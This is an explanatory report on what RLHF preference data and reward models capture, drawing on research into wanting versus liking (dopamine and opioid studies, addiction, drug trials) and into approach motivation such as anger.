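# Does human feedback express approval, desire or approach motivation, and what do reward models learn from it?

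## What are wanting, liking, approval and approach motivation, and what is a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially chatbots, on people's judgements of what those systems produce. People compare or rate responses, developers train a second model to predict those judgements, and the chatbot then learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Developers usually call the judgements "preferences". Psychologists and neuroscientists make finer distinctions. A person can feel drawn to a thing, enjoy it, deliberately desire it, approve of it or simply move toward it, and any of these can lead to the same click.

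Suppose a user stays up until two in the morning talking to a chatbot. She enjoys it less than she did last week and would advise a friend not to take up the habit. Before putting her phone down, she taps the thumbs-up under the last reply.

That tap could mean several things. The reply may have made her laugh, or it may have answered her question, so that she judged it a good answer without enjoying it much. She may want more replies like it, or she may tap thumbs-up under most replies. The tap doesn't contradict her advice to the friend, because it concerns one reply and the advice concerns a whole evening, or a month of evenings. Whatever she meant, the developer records a single positive mark. To ask what that mark expresses, we need names for the possibilities.

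### The states behind a preference

Neuroscientists use "wanting", or incentive salience, to mean the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, exerts on attention and action. For example, someone who wasn't thinking about food may smell bread from a bakery and walk in before deciding to. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes this pull as a temporary peak, often set off by a cue, which makes the cue itself attractive. Its strength depends on the person's state as well as the cue, which is why he thinks it unwise to shop while hungry. He also points to Walter Mischel's experiments on self-control, in which children could have one marshmallow immediately or two if they waited. The children found waiting much harder when they could see a marshmallow, although the offer was the same.

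Liking is the pleasure a person feels, or the hedonic reaction she shows, while she is having something, such as her enjoyment of a peach's sweetness as she eats it. Researchers can look for liking without asking people what they feel. For example, newborns relax their faces and lick their lips when they taste something sweet, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter. Berridge puts 'wanting' and 'liking' in quotation marks when he means the underlying processes, which can occur with or without a conscious feeling. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) attributes wanting, but not liking, to the brain's dopamine systems.

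Expected pleasantness is a forecast of how much one will enjoy something, which is different from both wanting and liking. A diner can order the fish because she thinks she will like it, yet feel no pull toward it. She can also be wrong about whether she will like it.

Ordinary speech mostly uses "wanting" to mean a deliberate wish for an outcome, based on what one believes about it. This is desire, or cognitive desire where the shorter term might confuse. Someone who books a dental check-up desires it in this sense, though nothing about the clinic attracts her and she expects no pleasure there. Berridge describes such wanting as goal-oriented and based on memory and on expectations of what an act will bring about. Desire and incentive salience usually occur together, and incentive salience makes the desire more urgent. Berridge and Robinson (2016), in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization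 Theory of Addiction*, give a case in which they conflict. A recovering addict sincerely desires to abstain, but meets a cue for the drug, "wants" it and relapses. English uses the same verb for both states, as when a smoker wants to quit but also wants a cigarette.

Philosophers often use "desire" more broadly than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory identifies desires with dispositions to act. If Nora desires tea, she is disposed to get some, and her good feelings and recurring thoughts about tea are side effects. Under that theory, almost anything a user does repeatedly is evidence of a desire, which would make clicks easy to interpret. But the theory would also count both the smoker's resolution and her craving as desires, because both dispose her to act, so the narrower meaning is more useful for interpreting feedback.

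Approval, or endorsement, is the reflective judgement that a thing, or one's own response to it, is good or right. For example, a man who finds a wallet full of cash may be tempted to keep it, hand it in without feeling any satisfaction, and still judge that he did the right thing. Philosophers disagree about what endorsement consists of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, it appears to be a higher-order desire (a desire about one's own desires) in Harry Frankfurt's early work, while for Gary Watson it is a judgement that one's action makes sense in terms of one's values. A rater could express something close to approval in Watson's sense just by judging a response against her values. To find out whether she approves in Frankfurt's sense, someone would have to ask her whether she wants to want responses of that kind, which she can't express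 with a thumbs-up button.

Approach motivation is the impulse to move toward something, whether it feels good or bad. For example, a driver who is furious at being cut off may get out at a red light and walk up to the other car. His anger has negative valence, meaning that it feels bad, but it moves him toward the other driver. Psychologists traditionally paired approach with good feelings and avoidance with bad ones, and anger is the standard counterexample. Elliot, Eder and Harmon-Jones (2013), in *Approach–Avoidance Motivation and Emotion*, could not agree on a definition. Elliot and Eder tie approach to reward and incentive, while Harmon-Jones suggests that the field may need a definition that separates evaluation from the tendency to act. Harmon-Jones, Harmon-Jones and Price (2013), in *What is approach motivation?*, argue that negative stimuli sometimes evoke approach, that approach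 can itself be unpleasant, and that it can arise without a stimulus.

A user who types a long, angry answer to a chatbot is approaching it in the sense Harmon-Jones prefers. Anyone who assumes that approach follows reward will take her message as a sign that she got something good. Elliot and colleagues also warn that without an independent measure of reward, a researcher can reason in a circle, inferring that a thing is rewarding because people approach it and then explaining the approach by the reward. A developer who infers a preference from use and then explains the use by that preference makes the same mistake.

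### Eight combinations of wanting, liking and approving

An informal 2011 essay classifies things by whether a person wants them, likes them and approves of them, and gives an example of each of the eight combinations. Its author enjoys reading non-fiction and approves of it but seldom gets himself to start, so he has liking and approval without wanting. He plays disc golf every day, resents anything that stops him and approves of it as exercise, but he mostly feels stress and anger while playing, so he has wanting and approval without liking. A friend of his no longer gets pleasure or a lift from coffee but still feels she must have it in the morning, so she wants it without liking or approving of it. The author approves of volunteering in a soup kitchen but neither wants to do it nor likes it.

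This is one writer's classification, based on examples from his own life, rather than a research finding. One reader replied that voluntary work done with other people is often a great pleasure, which would put it in a different cell for that reader. The grid also doesn't allow for degrees. The late-night user began in the same cell as the essay's heroin addict, who craves the drug, enjoys it and wishes he were free of it. As her enjoyment fades, she is gradually moving toward the coffee drinker's cell, and there is no particular evening when she changes cells. Nor does the grid have a separate axis for deliberate desire. The essay treats wanting as motivation in general, so the dental check-up and the smell of bread would both count.

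One reader asked whether the grid came from an established theory of emotion that already distinguished liking, desiring and approving. It partly resembles the theory in *The cognitive structure of emotions* (Ortony, Clore and Collins, 2022; first edition 1988), which starts from the idea that people construe the world as events, as actions for which someone is responsible, and as objects. People are pleased by events that serve their goals, approve of actions that meet their standards, and like objects that appeal to them. Approval therefore means roughly the same thing in the book and in the essay. But the book defines desirability by goals, which makes it closer to deliberate desire than to the pull of a cue, and it treats liking as an attitude to an object that a person can hold even when the object is absent. The theory sorts emotions by what they respond to and was not built to separate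 craving from enjoyment.

### From judgements to a reward model

RLHF exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, Lambert observes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, which makes the method workable.

The process starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text and, usually, to follow instructions from worked examples. Developers give it a prompt and collect two responses, and a person picks the better one. That person may be a paid annotator following detailed written guidelines or an ordinary user who is shown two answers side by side. Because the judgment is relative, it is informative even when both responses are wrong, as long as one is less wrong. Developers try to use responses from the model they are training or a closely related one, because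 models respond differently and comparisons of another model's output transfer less well. Collecting these comparisons can cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

Next, developers fit the reward model. This is typically another language model, altered so that it reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, written r. To connect the numbers to people's choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person chooses response A over response B:

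P(A over B) = 1/(1+exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. If they are equal, the formula gives a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. If people choose A three times in four, the gap must be the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising −log P(chosen over rejected), averaged over all the recorded pairs. Adding the same constant to the scores of both responses changes nothing, so r has no natural zero and a score of 5 does not by itself mean that a response is good.

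The formula assumes that each response to a given prompt has one score, r, which stays the same whichever response it is compared with. The usual version also assumes that the score is the same for every rater, so it treats disagreement between people, or between one person's choices on different days, as noise around a common value. The formula also puts all the scores on a single scale. If people choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the two sets of three-to-one odds multiply to nine to one, so the model predicts that they will choose A over C 90% of the time. They might not, particularly if they chose A over B for being more fun and B over C for being more sensible.

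The last stage trains the chatbot itself, now called the policy, which is a rule for producing responses. The policy answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The policy therefore learns to produce more of whatever r measures. People need not read the answers, because the reward model scores them. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the policy from moving too far from its starting point.

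### Explicit feedback and implicit signals

The comparisons described so far are explicit feedback, meaning judgements people give when asked. Lambert describes several formats. Annotators can score a single response from 1 to 5, or place a pair on a graded scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early work used an eight-step scale with no option for a tie, then reduced the answer to "A" or "B" before training the reward model. Consumer products often have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under single responses, and some algorithms train directly on those ratings.

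Implicit signals are behaviour, such as clicks, session length, return visits and follow-up messages, that a product records during use and someone later interprets as evidence of preference. Together they measure engagement, or how much people use the product. The late-night user gives both explicit and implicit signals. She answers a question, however vague, when she gives a thumbs-up, but her four-hour session isn't a response to any question, so an analyst has to decide whether it reflects delight, compulsion or a problem the chatbot failed to solve.

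The boundary is not always clear. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures for each request, and Lambert reports that companies train on the user's selection. The user may be taking the picture she needs without meaning to grade the others.

The 2011 essay conjectures that approval is a weak motive, which governs behaviour only where an act takes almost no effort and little else rewards or punishes it. Approval could therefore govern whether someone announces a plan to learn Swahili, but not whether they study it. If so, a thumbs-up ought to express approval better than opening the app does, because both take a second but opening the app brings a reward. This is armchair psychology, and people surely tap thumbs-up out of delight as well, but it makes a prediction that evidence could overturn.

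The terms engineers use do not settle which state they are measuring. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert traces "reward" to research on conditioning and animal behaviour, and quotes a passage that likens the slope of a reinforcement learner's value function (its running estimate of future reward) to incentive motivation, which is close to wanting. "Preference" suggests a comparative judgement, which is closer to approval. Drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, Lambert also separates choice, "what do I want?", from preference, "is X better than Y?", and concedes that a reward model at best compresses many dimensions into one number. An annotator following written guidelines and a user awake at two in the morning can both supply comparisons, but the formula uses the same r for both, so r does not identify which state it measures.

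## Do wanting and liking really come apart?

Whether a reward model's score measures wanting or liking matters only if one can change while the other doesn't. If they always rose and fell together, a chatbot trained to satisfy one would satisfy the other too. The clearest evidence that they can change separately comes from rats. Researchers can alter a rat's brain chemistry far more drastically than a person's, and they can judge whether it likes a taste without needing a verbal report.

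### How to measure pleasure and pull in a rat

Rats react to sweet and bitter tastes much as human newborns do, and they also lick their paws when they taste something sweet. To measure liking, a researcher fits a rat with a small tube that leads into its mouth, sends some sugar solution through it, films the rat and counts these reactions in the slow-motion footage. The rat doesn't have to approach the sugar, work for it or decide to drink it, so even a rat with no motivation would taste it.

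Researchers measure wanting by what a rat does to get a reward, such as how hard it works or whether it climbs a barrier, and by how it responds to cues. When a lever slides out of the wall just before food drops into a dish, some rats run to the dish, but others run to the lever and sniff and nibble it. The lever gives them nothing to eat, so their interest in it is good evidence that the cue itself attracts them.

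Not everyone accepts that a rat's face reveals an emotion. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, whose view Berridge discusses, thinks that science cannot determine whether animals feel anything and that what people say about their feelings is the best evidence of emotion. Berridge replies that we can't be certain of other people's feelings either, and that people asked to explain their feelings often construct an account of what they think they should feel. We don't have to settle whether to call the rat's reaction pleasure in order to test by experiment whether the reaction and the rat's pursuit of food can change separately.

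### What dopamine changes

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine produced pleasure. If so, drugs that block dopamine receptors should have weakened rats' reactions to sugar. Berridge and his colleagues gave rats these drugs, and the reactions didn't change. They then used a toxin to destroy dopamine connections, removing 98–99% of the dopamine in two central reward areas. Robinson and Berridge write in their thirty-year review that these rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But when sugar solution reached their mouths through the tube, they reacted to it as normal rats do.

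Two results suggest that the reactions reflected how much the rats liked a taste and were not mere reflexes, which would survive almost any damage. The dopamine-depleted rats could still learn to dislike a sweet taste through taste-aversion training, and then gaped at it. A drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine also increased their liking reactions.

Conversely, when researchers stimulated rats' dopamine systems, the rats sought and ate more food but showed no more liking for it. *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) concluded from this literature and a new depletion study that dopamine gives rewards incentive salience, but is responsible for neither the pleasure of a reward nor learning to predict it.

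Liking depends on much smaller areas than wanting does. *Multicomponential affective processes modulating food-seeking behaviors* (Stussi and Pool, 2022) describes small "hedonic hotspots" scattered through the brain's reward regions, where opioids and some other natural brain chemicals increase pleasure. One is in the shell of the nucleus accumbens, deep in the forebrain. According to *Exploring wanting and liking during positive human-animal interactions* (2026), drugs that stimulate opioid receptors make rats want food more when injected into this shell, but increase liking only when injected into one quarter of its inner part.

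Opioids affect both wanting and liking, so it is wrong to think of dopamine as the wanting chemical and opioids as the liking chemical. This complicates the human drug studies described below, because a drug that blocks opioids could lower wanting, liking or both, depending on where it acts most strongly.

### Rats that pursued a cue for something disgusting

These experiments leave open a simple account of wanting, which is that animals are drawn to whatever they remember enjoying. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested it with salt. (The Robinson here is Mike Robinson; Berridge's co-author on addiction is Terry Robinson.)

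The experiment used twelve rats and three levers. One lever appeared, with its own sound, just before a salt solution about three times as concentrated as seawater flowed into the rat's mouth. A second lever appeared before a sugar solution, and nothing followed the third. The rats found the salt disgusting. After a few pairings, they turned away from its lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled the sugar lever.

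After at least fifty pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that imitate the brain signals of severe salt deficiency, a state these rats had never experienced. The next day, the levers appeared without salt or sugar. The rats went to the salt lever when it first appeared, and grasped, sniffed and nibbled it within seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They still ignored the lever that predicted nothing and were no keener than before on the sugar lever, so the injections hadn't just made them more active. When their salt levels returned to normal some days later, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they hadn't tasted the concentrated solution again.

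Robinson and Berridge explain this with a formula for a cue's incentive salience at the moment an animal meets it:

incentive salience = (r_t + log κ) + γV(s_t+1)

Here r_t is the value the animal has learned for the cue (unrelated to the reward model's r). V(s_t+1) is the value of what comes next, which γ discounts because it lies in the future. The new term, κ, stands for the current state of the animal's brain and body. In the state in which the animal learned about the cue, κ is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. Suppose the learned value is −2 and salt deficiency raises κ to 20. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the total, leaving aside what comes next, becomes about +1 and the cue attracts the animal. The sign can change because the logarithm of κ is added to the learned value, whereas multiplying −2 by any positive κ would leave it negative.

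The experiment shows that wanting doesn't need a memory of liking. The wanting is also hard to explain by expected pleasantness, at least when the expectation is based on past experience, because every past experience of this taste was bad. In earlier experiments, rats that had learned to perform an action to get salt often didn't work harder for it when they first became deficient in salt. They had to taste it again and find that it was now pleasant. Encountering the cue apparently triggered wanting in a way that a calculation from memory could not.

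But the experiment does not show wanting without liking. Over 80% of the rats made some liking faces near the end of the salt lever's appearances, before they had tasted any salt that day. When the researchers later gave them the salt, liking reactions were forty times more frequent than on any previous day. The deficiency reversed both wanting and liking, and the change in wanting was visible before the rats had any new pleasure to learn from.

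Wanting and liking separate more sharply in experiments that Terry Robinson and Berridge call "wanting what hurts". If a rod gives mild electric shocks, rats normally touch it once or twice and then avoid it. Researchers activated the brain's wanting circuits by stimulating part of the amygdala each time a rat encountered the rod. These rats touched the rod repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it. The stimulation didn't make the shocks pleasant. When researchers instead paired the same stimulation with either sugar or cocaine, rats pursued the one it was paired with and ignored the other.

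In animals, the separation between wanting and liking is about as well established as any finding in behavioural neuroscience. Researchers have removed wanting and left liking intact, increased wanting without increasing liking, and made animals want something painful. All of these experiments used toxins, electrodes or lasers, so they show that the two can separate when someone interferes with the brain, but not how often they do so in an undisturbed animal.

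### From wanting to addiction

In 1993 Terry Robinson and Berridge used the difference between wanting and liking to explain why people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended, and why some become addicted to drugs, such as nicotine, that give no great pleasure. Most explanations held that people take drugs for pleasure and then keep taking them to avoid withdrawal, which left both facts puzzling.

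According to their incentive-sensitization theory, taking a drug repeatedly, with breaks, makes some people's dopamine systems react more strongly to the drug and its cues. This change, called sensitization, can last for years after the person stops. Because dopamine drives wanting but not liking, the person wants the drug more without enjoying it more. Cues and vivid thoughts of the drug can both trigger this wanting, and stress can make it stronger. Wanting also depends on the setting. For example, flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette on a long flight until near the end, when they will soon be able to have one.

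The theory doesn't require liking to fade, although people often assume it does. Robinson and Berridge accept some of the blame, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed pleasure declining. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more. Their liking for it stayed high, so the ratio of wanting to liking rose. The coffee drinker in the 2011 essay, who gets no lift from her morning cup but must have it, would be an extreme case.

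A stranger result comes from an experiment in which cocaine users could press either of two buttons. On one day, one button delivered saline and the other a dose of cocaine too small to produce any feeling or any detectable change in the heart or circulation. The users said that both buttons were worthless, and often insisted that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Their behaviour expressed a preference that they didn't feel and wrongly described, so asking people what they want can't always settle the question.

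Parkinson's disease is the closest human parallel to the rat experiments, because it destroys dopamine neurons and doctors treat it with drugs that act on dopamine. Patients with low dopamine can be apathetic about food and other rewards, yet they rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as healthy people do. Up to 45% of patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, in some cases for gambling, shopping, sex or food. Some patients crave far more of their medication than doctors prescribe, and may visit several neurologists to get it, but they don't like it more than other patients do. In such patients, the amount of dopamine the medication released correlated with how much they said they wanted it, but not with how much they said they liked it.

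Some researchers still see escape from withdrawal and distress as the main motive for addiction. Others think that drug-taking becomes an automatic habit. Robinson and Berridge reply that a fixed habit couldn't explain how people with addictions constantly find new ways to raise money and locate a supplier. They accept that weak self-control contributes to addiction. Critics have also argued that people can become addicted to opioids such as heroin without the dopamine systems on which incentive-sensitization theory depends. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, answer that the theory does cover opioids.

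The theory also applies only to a minority of people. Only 25–40% of those who try heroin become addicted, and many who misuse drugs in their twenties stop on their own. Robinson and Berridge now extend the theory to some people who gamble compulsively or binge on food, whose brains react unusually strongly to related cues. They think uncertainty about rewards may contribute. Rats approach a cue more eagerly when a reward follows it half the time than when a reward follows it every time, even though the reliable cue is more informative.

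Most of this account comes from the theory's founders, who are inclined to read the evidence in its favour. But even if sensitization turned out to be the wrong mechanism, the ten-year drinking study and the Parkinson's patients would still provide evidence that wanting can outgrow liking in addiction. That evidence is weaker than the rat experiments because it often relies on what people say about their own wanting, but it is strong enough that heavy use of an addictive product shouldn't be taken as proof of enjoyment.

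### Choices without drugs or disease

Most people who rate chatbots are not addicted to them, so the harder question is whether wanting and liking separate in ordinary choices. Litt, Khan and Shiv (2010), in *Lusting while loathing*, found that disappointing people could increase wanting while reducing liking. In their first experiment, people who missed out on a prize were willing to pay more for it than the winners were, but were more likely to trade it away once they got it. In the second, people denied an expected reward became more likely to choose a similar item, yet judged that item more negatively.

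The trading matters because a person who trades something away already has it, so she is no longer responding to the frustration of being without it. Litt, Khan and Shiv found that wanting and liking diverged mainly in people whose emotions are not very intense. They infer that strong feelings normally keep the two aligned, which would make the divergence an exception for most people. The results might also reflect a wish to undo a defeat more than a craving. A child who loses a toy in a game may desperately want to win it back, then lose interest within a minute of getting it.

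*Wanting, Liking, and Preference Construction* (Dai, Brendl and Ariely, 2010) distinguished a face's incentive value (its power to motivate people) from its likability (its emotional value). In the first study, people's behaviour showed that the two differed. Two further studies asked people directly and found that they were fully aware of both values and could report them side by side.

This suggests that people can give different answers to different questions about the same thing, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to collect better feedback. However, the participants may not have been reporting incentive salience, which, as Berridge defines it, can act without a person noticing, as it did in the cocaine users. A value that people can report at will may be closer to deliberate desire.

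In one experiment, researchers flashed happy or angry faces too briefly to be consciously seen, then offered participants a fruit drink. Berridge reports that thirsty participants poured more, drank more and would pay much more for the drink after happy faces than after neutral ones, and did the reverse after angry faces. Their ratings of their own mood didn't change, and people who weren't already thirsty showed no effect. The experiment shows that what people are willing to pay can change for reasons they can't report, but it doesn't separate wanting from liking, because mood isn't the same as enjoyment of a drink.

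### Drug experiments on healthy volunteers

If human brains work like rat brains, a drug that blocks dopamine should reduce how much people want things but not how much they like them. *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* (Soutschek, Weber and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a randomised, double-blind trial with 116 healthy young people, most of them students in Zurich. Forty received amisulpride, which blocks dopamine receptors, 37 received naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, and 39 received a placebo. They then rated how much they wanted and how much they liked forty everyday items, such as candles and batteries, before and after a game in which they could win them.

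The researchers expected amisulpride to lower wanting and naltrexone to lower both wanting and liking. Neither prediction held fully. Average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, were as follows:

| | Placebo | Naltrexone | Amisulpride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Liking | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.4 |

Naltrexone, the opioid drug, modestly reduced wanting (p = 0.04) but did not significantly change liking. The dopamine drug had no measurable effect on either rating. Across items, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.71, so each accounted for about half of the variation in the other.

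Results from the game also did not replicate the same laboratory's earlier finding that winning and losing items affected wanting and liking differently. This time the difference between the effects was not significant. Losing an item reduced liking for it more than winning it did, while wanting was about the same for lost and won items. Litt, Khan and Shiv also found that losing reduced liking, but their losers came to want the prize more.

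Soutschek and colleagues give three possible reasons for the missing dopamine effect: the dose may have been relatively weak, they took no ratings before giving the drugs, and ratings may be less sensitive than behaviour. *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption* (2020) supports the last possibility. Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues gave 131 volunteers the same two drugs at the same doses, or a placebo. Participants squeezed a handgrip to earn chocolate milk or a gentle stroke on the forearm, and squeezing harder improved their chance of getting the reward. Electrodes on the face recorded smiling and frowning.

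Both drugs reduced the effort people made for the milk, from an average score of 80.2 with the placebo to 75.0 with amisulpride and 73.5 with naltrexone. There was no such difference for touch. Once the reward arrived, only naltrexone seemed to affect smiling. People who took the placebo smiled more at rewards they liked more, but people who took naltrexone did not. This roughly matches the rat research, in which dopamine is involved in pursuit and opioids in both pursuit and pleasure.

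The smiling result is fragile, because it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.09), although a Bayesian analysis supported it. The muscle used in smiling also tightens in response to very unpleasant things, though none of the rewards here were unpleasant. *Opioid-blunted cortisol response to stress is associated with increased negative mood* (2022) reports a later experiment that used a similar task with morphine, which stimulates opioid receptors. Morphine had no significant effect on effort for pleasant touch or on facial reactions to it.

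Neither amisulpride nor naltrexone changed how Korb's participants rated their wanting or liking, even though they squeezed less hard for food. A researcher with only the ratings would have concluded that the drugs did nothing. Other human studies, which Robinson and Berridge cite, found that lower dopamine reduced people's reported wanting for food or drugs without changing their reported liking, so ratings sometimes reflect the change, but not reliably.

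The most direct challenge to the distinction between wanting and liking comes from a study of music. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2019) gave 27 people three treatments in separate sessions: levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine; risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors; and a placebo. According to a summary by the Catalan research institute ICREA, participants rated their pleasure during and after each song and said how much of their own money they would spend on it, and researchers measured the electrical activity of their skin as a sign of emotion. Levodopa raised both pleasure and motivation, and risperidone lowered both.

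If dopamine has nothing to do with liking, pleasure shouldn't have changed. But music may be unusual. Much of the enjoyment of a song comes from waiting for a chorus or the resolution of a chord, so it might be impossible to enjoy a song without also wanting the next few seconds of it. A rating of "pleasure" would then include some wanting. Opioids matter for music as well. In a double-blind crossover study, *Anhedonia to music and mu-opioids* (Mallik, Chanda and Levitin, 2017) found that naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, dulled both positive and negative emotional responses to music. If anticipation does mix wanting with liking in music, the same may be true of chatbot replies. Reading a reply is far less like having sugar water squirted onto the tongue than like following a song, because people read over time and partly in anticipation of what comes next.

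### When both questions ask for a forecast

Many human studies may have failed to separate wanting from liking because they measured neither. Pool and colleagues (2016) systematically reviewed the methods used in *Measuring wanting and liking from animals to humans*. Most studies used definitions that matched the animal research, but many measured wanting in much the same way as others measured liking. Pool and colleagues think expected pleasantness is a major source of confusion.

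For example, a researcher might show someone a picture of a chocolate bar and ask how much she wants it, then how much she likes it. She isn't eating chocolate, so she has no pleasure from it to report. She may answer both questions by remembering chocolate and predicting how nice it would be now. If she does, her answers will agree closely, but this shows only that she used the same prediction for both. Pool and colleagues connect this prediction with deliberate desire, and distinguish it from both the wanting and the liking that researchers measure in animals.

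This criticism applies to Soutschek's trial. The volunteers had seen the items beforehand but didn't use them while rating them, which Soutschek and colleagues acknowledge may have made their measure of liking less sensitive. Some of the 0.71 correlation may therefore reflect a shared forecast, and the lack of an effect of naltrexone on liking is weak evidence about pleasure. But Korb's participants rated the milk after tasting it, so their unchanged liking ratings are harder to dismiss.

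*Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression* (2026) reports a taste test with a better design. People with and without major depression repeatedly rated how much they wanted and liked food, first from a picture and then as they looked at it closely, smelled it and tasted it. At the picture stage, those with depression gave lower ratings for wanting but not for liking. Liking at that stage can only be a forecast, so depressed participants expected to enjoy the food about as much as others did but wanted it less. People therefore distinguished between wanting the food and expecting to like it in their own ratings, without taking any drug.

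Some psychologists have tried to avoid self-report by using reaction times. In an implicit association test, people sort words or pictures into categories, and faster responses to some pairings suggest a mental link between them. In an approach-avoidance task, people make movements toward or away from pictures, though people can approach things without wanting them. A fast response is also not a more accurate measure of preference just because the person had no time to think. *Implicit measures of "wanting" and "liking" in humans* (2015) describes what these tests should show if they work. Heavy drug users should have higher implicit wanting scores than light users but not higher liking scores, and an intervention that changes wanting should change only the wanting score. Experiments gave inconsistent results, and the review discusses whether the tests are valid measures of either state.

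Brain scans don't remove the problem either. *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals* (2026) reports that one brain region responded to cues for a reward and another responded when juice arrived, which fits the distinction between wanting and liking. But the researchers treat this interpretation as an inference because they had not asked participants how much they enjoyed the juice.

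### Could it be two wants?

The psychologist Agnes Moors (2014) makes a more basic objection that better measurement alone wouldn't answer. Her paper *Dissociations registered in different behavioral channels may point at conflicting wantings* starts from the idea that people act to bring about goals. Normally, we want and like the same things. A person who seems to want something she dislikes may have two conflicting goals, one that makes her approach and like the thing and another that makes her avoid and dislike it. Often one goal is short-term and the other long-term.

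The late-night chatbot user from the beginning of this report fits this description. She wants another reply and would enjoy it. She also wants to be rested tomorrow, and dislikes what she is doing when she thinks about tomorrow. An observer who measured her behaviour against the first goal and her feelings against the second would find wanting without liking, even though she would like each of the things she wants. The losers in Litt, Khan and Shiv's experiment could also have had two goals, to reverse a defeat and to own something nice.

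Moors's account explains the strongest evidence less well. Rats without dopamine pursued nothing but still reacted to sugar, so they did not seem torn between two goals. It is hard to name a goal that the rats in the shock-rod experiment enjoyed achieving. The cocaine users felt nothing from the dose they kept choosing. In these cases, the simplest description is still that wanting and liking depend on different processes. But for everyday mixed feelings in healthy people, conflict between goals is often at least as plausible an explanation, and an experiment that records one act and one rating can't rule it out. A researcher would need to ask about each goal separately and measure enjoyment while the person is experiencing the reward.

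*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) raises a related objection about how common these separations are. It accepts that wanting and liking can separate but argues that wanting normally works by changing how rewarding a thing is, so a hungry person both wants food more and likes it more. On this view, exceptions often come from artificial interference with dopamine, including by addictive drugs. The salt experiment fits this view better than its fame suggests, because the deficient rats ended up liking salt too. The findings on disappointed prize-seekers and depressed tasters fit less easily, because nobody had given those people a drug.

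For healthy people making ordinary choices, the evidence supports a weaker claim than it does for rats or addiction. Wanting and liking can differ, but they usually overlap a great deal, and researchers disagree about whether a given gap reflects separate processes, competing goals or a poor forecast. Someone who chooses a candle probably likes candles. That inference is weaker when a cue is strong, when the person has just been denied something, or when a product has become a habit. It is weaker still when she is asked about her enjoyment only before she starts or after she stops. Researchers who run chatbot trials have adopted the distinction for this reason, but they can't be as certain of it as researchers who study rats.

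## Is approaching a thing, or approving of it, the same as wanting it?

People approach things out of anger, curiosity or a sense of duty as well as desire, and they also praise things they don't want. Someone who sees only the approach or the praise can easily mistake it for wanting.

### Anger feels bad but moves people forward

Anger is the standard example of an unpleasant emotion that can motivate approach, contrary to the old assumption that approach goes with good feelings. *On the Importance of Both Dimensional and Discrete Models of Emotion* (Harmon-Jones, Harmon-Jones and Summerell, 2017) reviews the evidence for treating an emotion's valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and its direction (approach or avoidance) as separate dimensions.

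On one account, anger often arises when something blocks a goal a person is already pursuing. For example, if a vending machine takes your money and keeps the chocolate, you may try to get it out some other way. Babies as young as two months make angry faces when a reward they have come to expect stops arriving. Rats on the attack will cross an electrified grid to reach another rat, whereas rats that fight out of fear will not.

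Anger also seems to move people forward. In one study, people rated photographs of posed facial expressions. The more determined a face looked, the angrier (a correlation of 0.92) and less joyful (−0.85) it looked, although determination feels good and anger feels bad. Harmon-Jones and colleagues think the two expressions look alike because people make both when they are about to overcome an obstacle.

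When people describe their own feelings, their ratings of emotion words mostly separate good from bad, which tends to obscure whether a feeling involves approach or avoidance. Once researchers statistically remove the effect of valence (how good or bad a feeling is), "hostile" and "irritable" group with "proud", "excited" and "strong". In experiments that provoked anger, angrier participants scored higher on a standard measure of "positive activation" but lower on happiness. The activation measure includes words such as "determined", so a high score may reflect drive more than pleasure.

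The best-known human evidence comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers compare a slow rhythm called alpha over the left and right frontal lobes, and usually take less alpha to mean more brain activity. Many had linked greater activity on the left to positive emotion. But people prone to anger also show relatively more activity on the left, and provoking people increases it. If greater left activity reflected positive emotion, anger should have the opposite effect, so the asymmetry seems to reflect approach instead. *Anger and Approach* (Carver and Harmon-Jones, 2009) replies to two critiques of this view.

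One experiment separated the feeling of anger from the impulse to act. Some participants believed they could do something about the situation that angered them, and others believed they could not. Both groups reported equal anger, but only those who believed they could act showed the shift to the left. If the EEG measure is sound, a person can be angry without being ready to act.

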